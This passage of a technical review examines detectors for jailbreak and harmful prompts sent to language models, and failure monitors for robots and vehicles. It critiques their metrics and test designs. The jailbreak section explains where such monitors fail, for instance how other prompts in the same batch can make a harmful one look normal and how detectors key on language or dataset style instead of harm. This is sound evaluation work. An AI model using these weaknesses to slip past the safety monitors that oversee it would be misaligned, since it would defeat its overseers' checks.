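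Another classifier identified which dataset a prompt came from, using the activations, with 96.6% accuracy. Eleven of the datasets contain only malicious or only harmless prompts, so recognising the dataset reveals the label. This cannot fully explain the gap, which was 12.5 points on five datasets that contain both kinds of prompt. Part of the fall in AUROC may instead come from pooling scores from a different probe for each withheld dataset, since those scores may not share a scale.

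### A detector built from safe prompts

Ganguly and colleagues' detector, T3, learns what safe prompts look like and flags anything that differs, without using known attacks. Its main training data are about 40,000 prompts from public collections of instructions for AI assistants. Three embedding models each turn a prompt into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings have similar lists.

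T3 then looks at neighbours. The neighbourhood of a safe training prompt is the region around it that reaches as far as its k-th nearest safe prompt. The neighbourhood of a new prompt reaches as far as its k-th nearest neighbour among the other prompts in the same test batch. For each embedding model, T3 calculates four features:

- whether the new prompt lies in the neighbourhood of any safe prompt;
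- how many safe prompts' neighbourhoods contain it, divided by a constant;
- what share of the safe prompts lie in the new prompt's own neighbourhood;
- whether that neighbourhood contains any safe prompt at all.

The paper calls these features precision, density, recall and coverage, but precision and recall here are not the precision and recall of a detector. The three embedding models give 12 features, and a standard model of normal data, fitted to the features of safe prompts, combines them into one score. Ganguly and colleagues tried two such models, a mixture of Gaussians and a one-class support vector machine, which draws a boundary around the normal data. The table gives the range across the two.

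| Harmful test prompts | AUROC | FPR@95 |
|---|---|---|
| OffensEval | 0.989–0.994 | 2–3% |
| Davidson hate speech | 0.987–0.991 | 4% |
| AdvBench | 0.958–0.968 | 16–17% |
| OR-Bench | 0.911–0.934 | 22–25% |
| JailbreakBench | 0.759–0.862 | 45–54% |
| HarmBench | 0.758–0.810 | 59–67% |
| XSTest | 0.580–0.679 | 81–88% |

On OffensEval, a collection of offensive tweets, T3 had an FPR@95 of 2%, compared with about 53% for the best guard model tested. T3 also did better than every rival on JailbreakBench, but it would still flag about half of all safe prompts to catch 95% of the harmful ones. On XSTest, which deliberately uses similar wording in safe and unsafe prompts, most of the guard models had higher AUROCs than T3.

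#### Separating harm or separating datasets?

T3 does best where the harmful prompts look least like instructions to an assistant. In most of the tests, the harmful prompts come from one dataset and the safe prompts come from the same collections as the training data. An offensive tweet therefore differs from a typical instruction in format as well as in offensiveness. The 2% false-positive rate for OffensEval was measured on instructions. The test contains no harmless tweets, so it doesn't show how often T3 would flag them.

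One of the rival detectors, AdaScale, scored the Davidson tweets as more normal than the instructions, with an AUROC of 0.106. Reversing its scores would give 0.894, so even a detector that failed badly gave the two datasets very different scores.

The same doubt applies to T3's results in other languages. One version had AUROCs between 0.977 and 0.982 on harmful prompts in 14 languages, and Ganguly and colleagues conclude that harmful content has a similar signature in every language. But they describe the safe training data as English. If the safe test prompts were also mostly English, T3 could have reached these AUROCs by detecting the change of language. A change of language made the Mahalanobis detector in MOOD raise false alarms on Swahili. Testing T3 on harmless prompts in each language would show whether it has the same problem.

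OR-Bench gives a fairer comparison because its safe and harmful prompts come from the same benchmark. The safe ones only sound alarming. Ganguly and colleagues trained a version of T3 on 3,500 of the safe prompts and tested it on 1,500 others and 600 harmful prompts. Its AUROC was above 0.91, which is good evidence that T3 can detect something closer to harm. However, it needed alarming but safe prompts to train on, and one version of Llama Guard had a lower FPR@95, at 15%.

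Ganguly and colleagues also ran a harder test on HH-RLHF, a dataset that pairs a reply people preferred with one they rejected. None of the methods, including T3, did significantly better than chance. They attribute this to the data, because the preferred replies contain a lot of toxic text and the two replies in a pair are often nearly identical. A rejected reply may also just be less helpful, so this result is little evidence about whether jailbreaks can be detected.

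The best evidence for T3 against a determined attacker comes from harmful requests that another research group had reworded as innocent-looking study questions. T3 detected these despite their educational framing, with an AUROC of 0.98 and an FPR@95 of 4.4%. But the rewording method may give the prompts a recognisable style, and nobody had chosen them to get a low score from T3. Genuine study questions on similar subjects would make a better set of safe cases.

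#### Attacks that arrive together

The last two of T3's four features depend on the other prompts in the test batch. If four safe training prompts lie at 0, 1, 2 and 3 on a line and k = 1, each one's neighbourhood extends 1 in both directions. A harmful prompt at 6 lies outside all of these neighbourhoods, so its first two features are zero. If the only other prompt in the batch is a harmful one at 6.2, the neighbourhood of the prompt at 6 extends only 0.2 and contains no safe prompts, so its last two features are also zero.

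If a harmless prompt at 2.4 replaces the second harmful prompt, the neighbourhood of the harmful prompt at 6 extends 3.6 and includes the safe prompt at 3. The third feature rises to 1/4 and the fourth to 1, so the harmful prompt looks more normal although it has not changed.

In a benchmark, many similar harmful prompts arrive together and tend to be each other's nearest neighbours, whereas a new jailbreak in a deployed service may arrive alone among thousands of ordinary messages. Ganguly and colleagues tested T3 without the two batch features on four sets of harmful prompts. AUROC stayed between 0.95 and 0.97, but FPR@95 rose from under 2% to between 21% and 35%. The higher rates are probably a better guide to how well T3 judges single prompts, even before allowing for differences between datasets.

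The third feature also depends on the size of the batch. If all the test prompts are safe, its expected value is k/n, where n is the number of prompts in the batch. With k = 5, that is 0.0005 for a batch of 10,000 and 0.16 for a batch of 32. Ganguly and colleagues used batches of 32 when they measured how much T3 slows a language model's text generation. The slowdown was only 1.5% to 6%, but a developer would have to fit T3's model of normal features to batches of that size or to a fixed pool of comparison prompts.

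#### Safe prompts from real users

T3's false-positive rates come from curated prompts, which may be tidier than the messages a deployed system receives. Tehabsim and colleagues measured how this difference affects other detectors. They set thresholds to flag 5% of prompts from Dolly, one of the collections in T3's training data. A detector that follows a model's activations from layer to layer then flagged 12% to 27% of real users' harmless prompts, depending on the model. Resetting the threshold on real users' prompts brought the false-positive rate back to about 5%, but on Llama-2 it cut the detector's average recall across the twelve jailbreak families from 97% to 57%.

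## How well are unforeseen failures caught in robots and vehicles?

Robots and vehicles can fail without an attacker because the physical world produces situations that their developers never recorded. These differ from long-tail events, which are rare but present in the data, such as a pedestrian carrying a mattress in a few frames out of millions. Developers can search their logs for long-tail events, collect more of them and train on them, but they can't do any of this for an unrecorded event until it happens.

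An event may be absent because nobody tested under the conditions that produce it, or simply by chance. If a situation arises in one run out of 10,000, the probability that 10,000 independent runs never include it is

(1 − 1/10,000)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ = 37%.

### What a clean record proves

Suppose a robot completes 10,000 independent runs without a failure. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of this is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, which drops to 5% when p is about 0.0003. The developer can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is no higher than about 3 in 10,000. In general, n runs without a failure give a 95% upper bound of about 3/n on the failure rate. A fleet that makes a million runs a year could still have about 300 failures in that time. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a million would take about three million runs without a failure.

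The calculation also assumes that future runs come from the same distribution as the tests. Ten thousand runs in dry weather put no limit on the failure rate in snow. If those runs repeat the same few routes, they are not independent, so they provide less evidence than the formula implies.

### Erratic plans and stalled tasks

Many recent robots learn a task by imitation, from recordings of people doing it successfully. The trained controller, or policy, uses camera images and joint positions to plan the next several movements. The robot carries out the first few, then plans again. The policies in the experiments below are generative, meaning they draw each plan at random from a learned range of plans. For the same scene, a policy might plan to pass an obstacle on the left one time and on the right the next, and both plans may be fine.

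Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies*, built a monitor called Sentinel that combines two detectors. The first, STAC, looks for erratic behaviour by comparing consecutive plans where they overlap in time. At each planning step it draws many plans instead of one, because two single plans can differ by chance. If half of the old plans pass on the left and half of the new ones do too, the policy has not changed its mind. STAC adds up the differences over the run:

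η = D(plans 1, plans 2) + D(plans 2, plans 3) + …,

where D measures the distance between two sets of plans. It raises an alarm when the total exceeds a threshold that 95% of successful runs stay below.

STAC cannot detect failures in which the robot does not behave erratically, such as when it puts an object in the wrong place or stands still. To catch these, the second detector asks a vision-language model, such as GPT-4o, whether the robot is failing, based on a description of the task, video of the run so far, the time elapsed and the time limit. GPT-4o took 14 seconds on average to respond. Agia and colleagues accept this delay because a stalled robot is less urgent than an erratic one.

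In one simulated task, two robots had to close a box, and the unfamiliar tests changed the box's dimensions. When most failures were erratic, STAC caught 99% of them and wrongly flagged 6% of successful runs. GPT-4o caught only 77%, probably because jittery movements are hard to see on video. In tests on the box task and another simulated task where most failures were stalls or steady mistakes, STAC caught only 44%. The two detectors together caught 93%, but their false-positive rate was seven percentage points higher than STAC's alone.

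The box task also shows why Agia and colleagues monitor the robot's behaviour rather than the scene. The policy still closed 41% of the unfamiliar boxes, but three detectors that measured how far the features of the camera images were from familiar ones flagged all of these successes.

On a physical robot that pushed a chair, Sentinel caught all ten failures and raised one false alarm in ten successful runs. A monitor that catches only 74% of failures would catch ten out of ten about 5% of the time, so the test does not rule out a recall that low.

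Agia and colleagues acknowledge that their two categories may not cover every failure. In their tests, a run counted as successful if the robot completed its task, so the results can't show whether Sentinel would detect a robot that closes the box but breaks something on the way.

### Nine scores learned from successful runs

FAIL-Detect, which Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) describe in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, uses only successful runs to train a score and set its threshold. The researchers compared nine scores:

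| Score | Input | When the score is high |
|---|---|---|
| logpZO | Observations | A flow network fails to turn the observation into ordinary noise |
| lopO | Observations | A flow network gives the observation a low density |
| NatPN | Observations | The observation provides little evidence for any of 64 known groups |
| DER | Observations and actions | A network estimates that it knows little about the right action |
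| RND | Observations and actions | A trained network fails to copy a fixed random one |
| CFM | Observations | The flow's path from observation to noise is unusually curved |
| SPARC | Actions | The planned movement is jerky |
| STAC | Actions | Consecutive plans disagree |
| PCA-kmeans | Observations | The observation is far from all 64 cluster centres |

Random network distillation (RND) uses a network with fixed random weights. A second network learns to reproduce the first network's outputs on data from successful runs. The second network tends to make larger errors on data unlike its training data, so RND uses the size of the error as the anomaly score.

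The new score, logpZO, comes from a network f that learns to turn an observation O into random noise Z by predicting the difference Z − O. For a new observation, the detector calculates

Ẑ = O + f(O)

and uses the squared length of Ẑ as the score. Xu and colleagues expect Ẑ to look like a draw from a standard Gaussian when the observation is familiar. But if training pairs each observation with independent noise, as is usual, the best prediction of Z − O from O alone is −O, because the noise averages zero. Ẑ should then be close to zero for familiar observations. If so, logpZO measures the network's prediction error rather than a density, much as RND does. This may be why it avoids the problem that density models had with house numbers.

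#### A threshold that changes during the task

Scores vary over the course of a task, since grasping an object produces more varied observations than reaching for it. FAIL-Detect therefore uses conformal calibration to set a different threshold for each moment:

1. Divide the successful calibration runs into two groups.
2. Use the first group to calculate the average score μ_t at each time t, and a scale s_t for how much scores normally vary then.
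3. For each run in the second group, find its largest excess over the average at any time, in units of s_t.
4. Choose h so that 95% of the runs in the second group have a largest excess below h.
5. Raise an alarm when a new run's score exceeds μ_t + h × s_t.

Suppose the average score is 2 while the robot reaches and 10 while it grasps, and h × s_t is 3 throughout. Adding 3 to each average gives thresholds of 5 and 13. A score of 8 during the reach raises an alarm, but it would not with a fixed threshold of 13.

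This limits false alarms to 5% of successful runs, counting an alarm at any point in a run, if the second group has at least 19 runs, the usual minimum. On the physical robots, the band for familiar towels used 23 runs, but the others used only 12 to 18. With 12 runs, even a threshold at the highest calibration value guarantees only that false alarms occur in at most about 8% of successful runs.

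#### Camera bumps, towels and spills

The four simulated tasks were placing a square nut on a rod, passing a hammer between two arms, moving a can and assembling a frame with a hanging tool. To create unfamiliar conditions, Xu and colleagues raised a camera by 10 cm in the middle of each run. The two physical tasks were folding a red towel twice, and setting a fallen cup upright while wiping up the spill. In one towel test, a person pulled the towel away after the first fold. In another, the towel started out crumpled, with a blue spatula beside it. According to the paper's main text, crumpled towels appeared in less than about 15% of the training data and the spatula never did, but according to a figure caption, both were absent. For the spill, the robot had to use a green towel after training only with white and grey ones.

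Xu and colleagues report balanced accuracy, the average of recall and the share of successful runs that raise no alarm. Random guessing scores 50%. Balanced accuracy averaged about 76% in simulation and 74% on the physical robots, but these figures use the best detector for each test, chosen after seeing the results. The safest single choice was logpZO, which ranked in the top three in 11 of 16 comparisons of accuracy in simulation, compared with 10 for RND.

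Speed was a clearer advantage. The fastest score's average alarm came before a successful run would normally end, whereas STAC's usually came later. On one graphics card, logpZO took about 0.04 seconds per step and STAC took 1.45, because STAC had to generate 256 plans each time. Much of the delay in STAC's alarms came from its fixed threshold. With the changing threshold, its average alarm on the familiar nut task came after 119 steps instead of 352, compared with about 151 steps for a successful run. However, the change improved STAC's accuracy in only five of eight settings.

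The results were worst on physical robots in unfamiliar settings. When thresholds were set using only familiar runs, most scores flagged most runs, including many successful ones, and some flagged nearly all of them. Xu and colleagues could fix this by recalibrating on successful runs from the new settings, which used a crumpled or green towel, but a developer can't do that before knowing the new setting exists. They also suggest that some of the alarms on successful runs were reasonable, since the robot was often slow or jerky. Whether a clumsy success should raise an alarm depends on the task, since clumsiness may matter more with a cup of hot coffee than with a towel.

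### Requiring two warning signs

*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) introduces FIPER, a monitor that raises an alarm only if recent observations are unfamiliar and the policy is also uncertain what to do. Requiring both is meant to avoid alarms on harmless novelty. FIPER measures unfamiliarity with random network distillation (RND) on the policy's own image features, and uncertainty with the entropy of a batch of sampled plans.

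Entropy works better than variance here because a good policy may have several distinct options. Suppose half of the sampled plans move the arm to −1 and half to +1, to pass an obstacle on either side. The variance is 1, but only two positions occur, so the entropy is 0.69 nats. If the plans are instead spread evenly between −1 and +1, some hit the obstacle. The variance falls to about 0.33, as if the policy were more certain, but the entropy over ten equal bins rises to 2.30 nats.

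The tests covered three simulated tasks and two physical ones (folding a rope into a pretzel shape and pushing a chair). The researchers used 50 successful runs per simulated task and ten per physical task for training and calibration. The table gives averages over the five tasks. Alarm time is the share of the maximum run length that had passed when a detector correctly flagged a failing run.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy | Alarm time |
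|---|---|---|
| FIPER | 0.78 | 0.30 |
| Plan entropy alone | 0.74 | 0.25 |
| logpZO, from FAIL-Detect | 0.69 | 0.35 |
| STAC, from Sentinel | 0.68 | 0.42 |
| RND on image features alone | 0.67 | 0.18 |

FIPER's accuracy ranged from 0.66 on sorting blocks to 0.96 on pushing a chair. On average, it caught 91% of failures but also flagged 35% of successful runs. With a stricter threshold, it flagged only 16% of successful runs but caught 72% of failures. The conformal guarantee covers the stricter threshold but not the one used for the table. When either sign alone could trigger an alarm, FIPER caught every failure but flagged 95% of successful runs.

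Römer and colleagues also used results on the test tasks to choose each method's type of threshold and the number of recent steps it combines. They needed no failures to train FIPER, but they used failures to choose these settings. All the methods had the same advantage, so the ranking of the methods is more trustworthy than the figures.

Because FIPER raises an alarm only when both signs appear, it misses failures that produce just one. Only the first sign appears if a policy confidently makes the wrong movement in an unfamiliar scene, and only the second may appear if it hesitates over an object that looks ordinary but is unusually heavy. In either case, a language model monitoring progress might eventually detect that the task isn't getting done.

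How a monitor combines scores over time also matters. Agia and colleagues reported a balanced accuracy above 90% for STAC on a task where the robot pushes a T-shaped block. Römer and colleagues measured 71% on the same data, with settings chosen to reward early alarms. They found that adding up a score over the whole run detects failures mainly because failed runs last longer. Measuring only how long a run has lasted could therefore detect failures in the same way, and equally late.

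Early alarms can also get too much credit, because these studies count an alarm at any point in a failed run as correct. On the T-shaped block, RND alone raised its correct alarms after an average of 2% of the maximum time, but its balanced accuracy was only 0.55. It flagged nearly every run at the start, and some of those runs later failed.

*ActProbe* (2026) reports that its monitor raised alarms based on planned actions before a failure became visible, including on tasks that were new to the monitor. But a new task doesn't necessarily produce a new kind of failure, since a robot may drop a new object in much the same way it dropped earlier ones.

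### Faults in which every reading looks normal

In *Detection of Unknown Unknowns in Autonomous Systems*, Banerjee and Gupta (2026) study faults that change how a system works without changing the distribution of its sensor readings. They call these faults "unknown unknowns" and argue that detectors of distribution shift are unsuited to them.

An aircraft's control surface might normally move up by 1 degree when the pilot's command is +1 and down by 1 degree when it is −1. If a fault reverses this response, half the commands are still +1 and half −1, and half the movements are still up and half down, so neither sensor's readings look unusual on their own. But the surface is now always 2 degrees from where the command should put it, so a detector that has a model of the normal relation between command and movement catches the fault at once.

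In this example the joint distribution of command and movement has changed, so a detector that models both together could also catch the fault. Whether such a fault counts as OOD depends on which readings the detector models together, and over what period. If a fault left every combination of readings unchanged, no detector could find it from those readings.

Banerjee and Gupta's own detector, SPIE-AD, uses sensor data to recover a small set of equations for how the system's readings relate to each other. It then checks whether newly recovered equations still match those of normal operation. This works only if a few equations can describe the system, which is more plausible for flight control than for a robot folding a towel.

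#### How untrained methods match published ones

The study also criticises two practices in testing detectors on sensor data. In the first, point adjustment, a detector that flags any moment of a fault gets credit for every moment of it. Suppose a recording has 10,000 time steps, including five faults of 100 steps each, and a detector flags 1% of steps at random. It hits each fault at least once with probability

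1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 63%.

The detector has learned nothing, and without adjustment its recall is 1% and its precision about 5%. Adjustment credits it with detecting about 317 faulty steps, which raises its recall to 63%. It still has only 95 false alarms, so its precision rises to about 77%.

The second practice is using the test labels to choose the threshold. With ten successful runs and ten failed ones, choosing the threshold that gives the best balanced accuracy lets random scores average 62% instead of 50%. In *The Threshold Paradox*, Cools, Stassin and Mahmoudi make the same criticism of detectors for industrial quality control, and point out that a method tuned this way is no longer unsupervised.

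Banerjee and Gupta found that, with both practices in place, simple untrained methods could match or beat published detectors. They then built eight benchmarks whose training data contained ordinary anomalies but none of the unknown unknowns in the test. Without the two practices, existing methods got sharply worse on these benchmarks. SPIE-AD outperformed the methods they compared it with on all eight, and on six other real-world datasets. Those six are better evidence that it works more widely, because Banerjee and Gupta designed the eight benchmarks around the kind of fault that SPIE-AD looks for, which gave it an advantage.

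### Predicting when a detector misses a person

A vehicle's camera system may overlook a pedestrian in a street scene too ordinary for an OOD detector to flag. The monitor in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch, 2026) directly estimates whether YOLOv8, a widely used program that finds objects in pictures, has missed anyone.

The monitor does need failure examples. Zimmermann and colleagues ran YOLOv8 on about 64,000 labelled photographs of people and marked each one unsafe if the program had missed at least one person. They used 90% of them for training and the rest to set the alarm threshold. The monitor condenses YOLOv8's internal features into one vector of 64 numbers and the features of DINO, a general vision model, into another. Training makes the two vectors point in similar directions for safe photographs and in different directions for unsafe ones.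 At runtime, the monitor raises an alarm if the angle between them exceeds the threshold.

The researchers set each monitor's threshold to give a 5% false-positive rate on familiar pictures, then measured YOLOv8's recall for people in the pictures that the monitor accepted. The unfamiliar pictures included cartoons, sketches, paintings, tattoos and scenes with bad weather.

| Monitor | Recall for people, familiar photographs | Recall for people, unfamiliar styles |
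|---|---|---|
| None (accept every picture) | 64.3% | 29.1% |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | 65.1% | 32.8% |
| ViM | 65.5% | 32.4% |
| Trained failure predictor | 84.5% | 34.2% |

On familiar photographs, the best OOD detector separated safe from unsafe pictures with an AUROC of 0.543, barely better than chance, compared with 0.929 for the trained predictor. This strongly supports Guérin and colleagues' argument that a monitor should detect the system's errors rather than unfamiliar inputs. But the comparison favours the predictor, because the OOD detectors had learned only from safe pictures. A plain classifier given the same labels and both sets of features reached 83.7%, so measuring angles contributed little.

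Recall is higher because the monitor rejects pictures in which YOLOv8 has probably missed someone, not because YOLOv8 finds more people. When the monitor rejects a picture, the vehicle needs a safe response, such as slowing down. The photographs come from a general collection rather than from vehicle cameras, so the results are weak evidence of how often a car would have to slow down for no reason.

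The trained predictor's advantage nearly disappears in unfamiliar styles. The paper's conclusion gives recall as 85% on both familiar and new kinds of picture, but its results give 34.2% for the new ones. Recall rose from 66.1% to 71.4% in bad weather, the most relevant of these conditions for a vehicle. On sketches, nearest-neighbour distance and ViM did better than the trained predictor.
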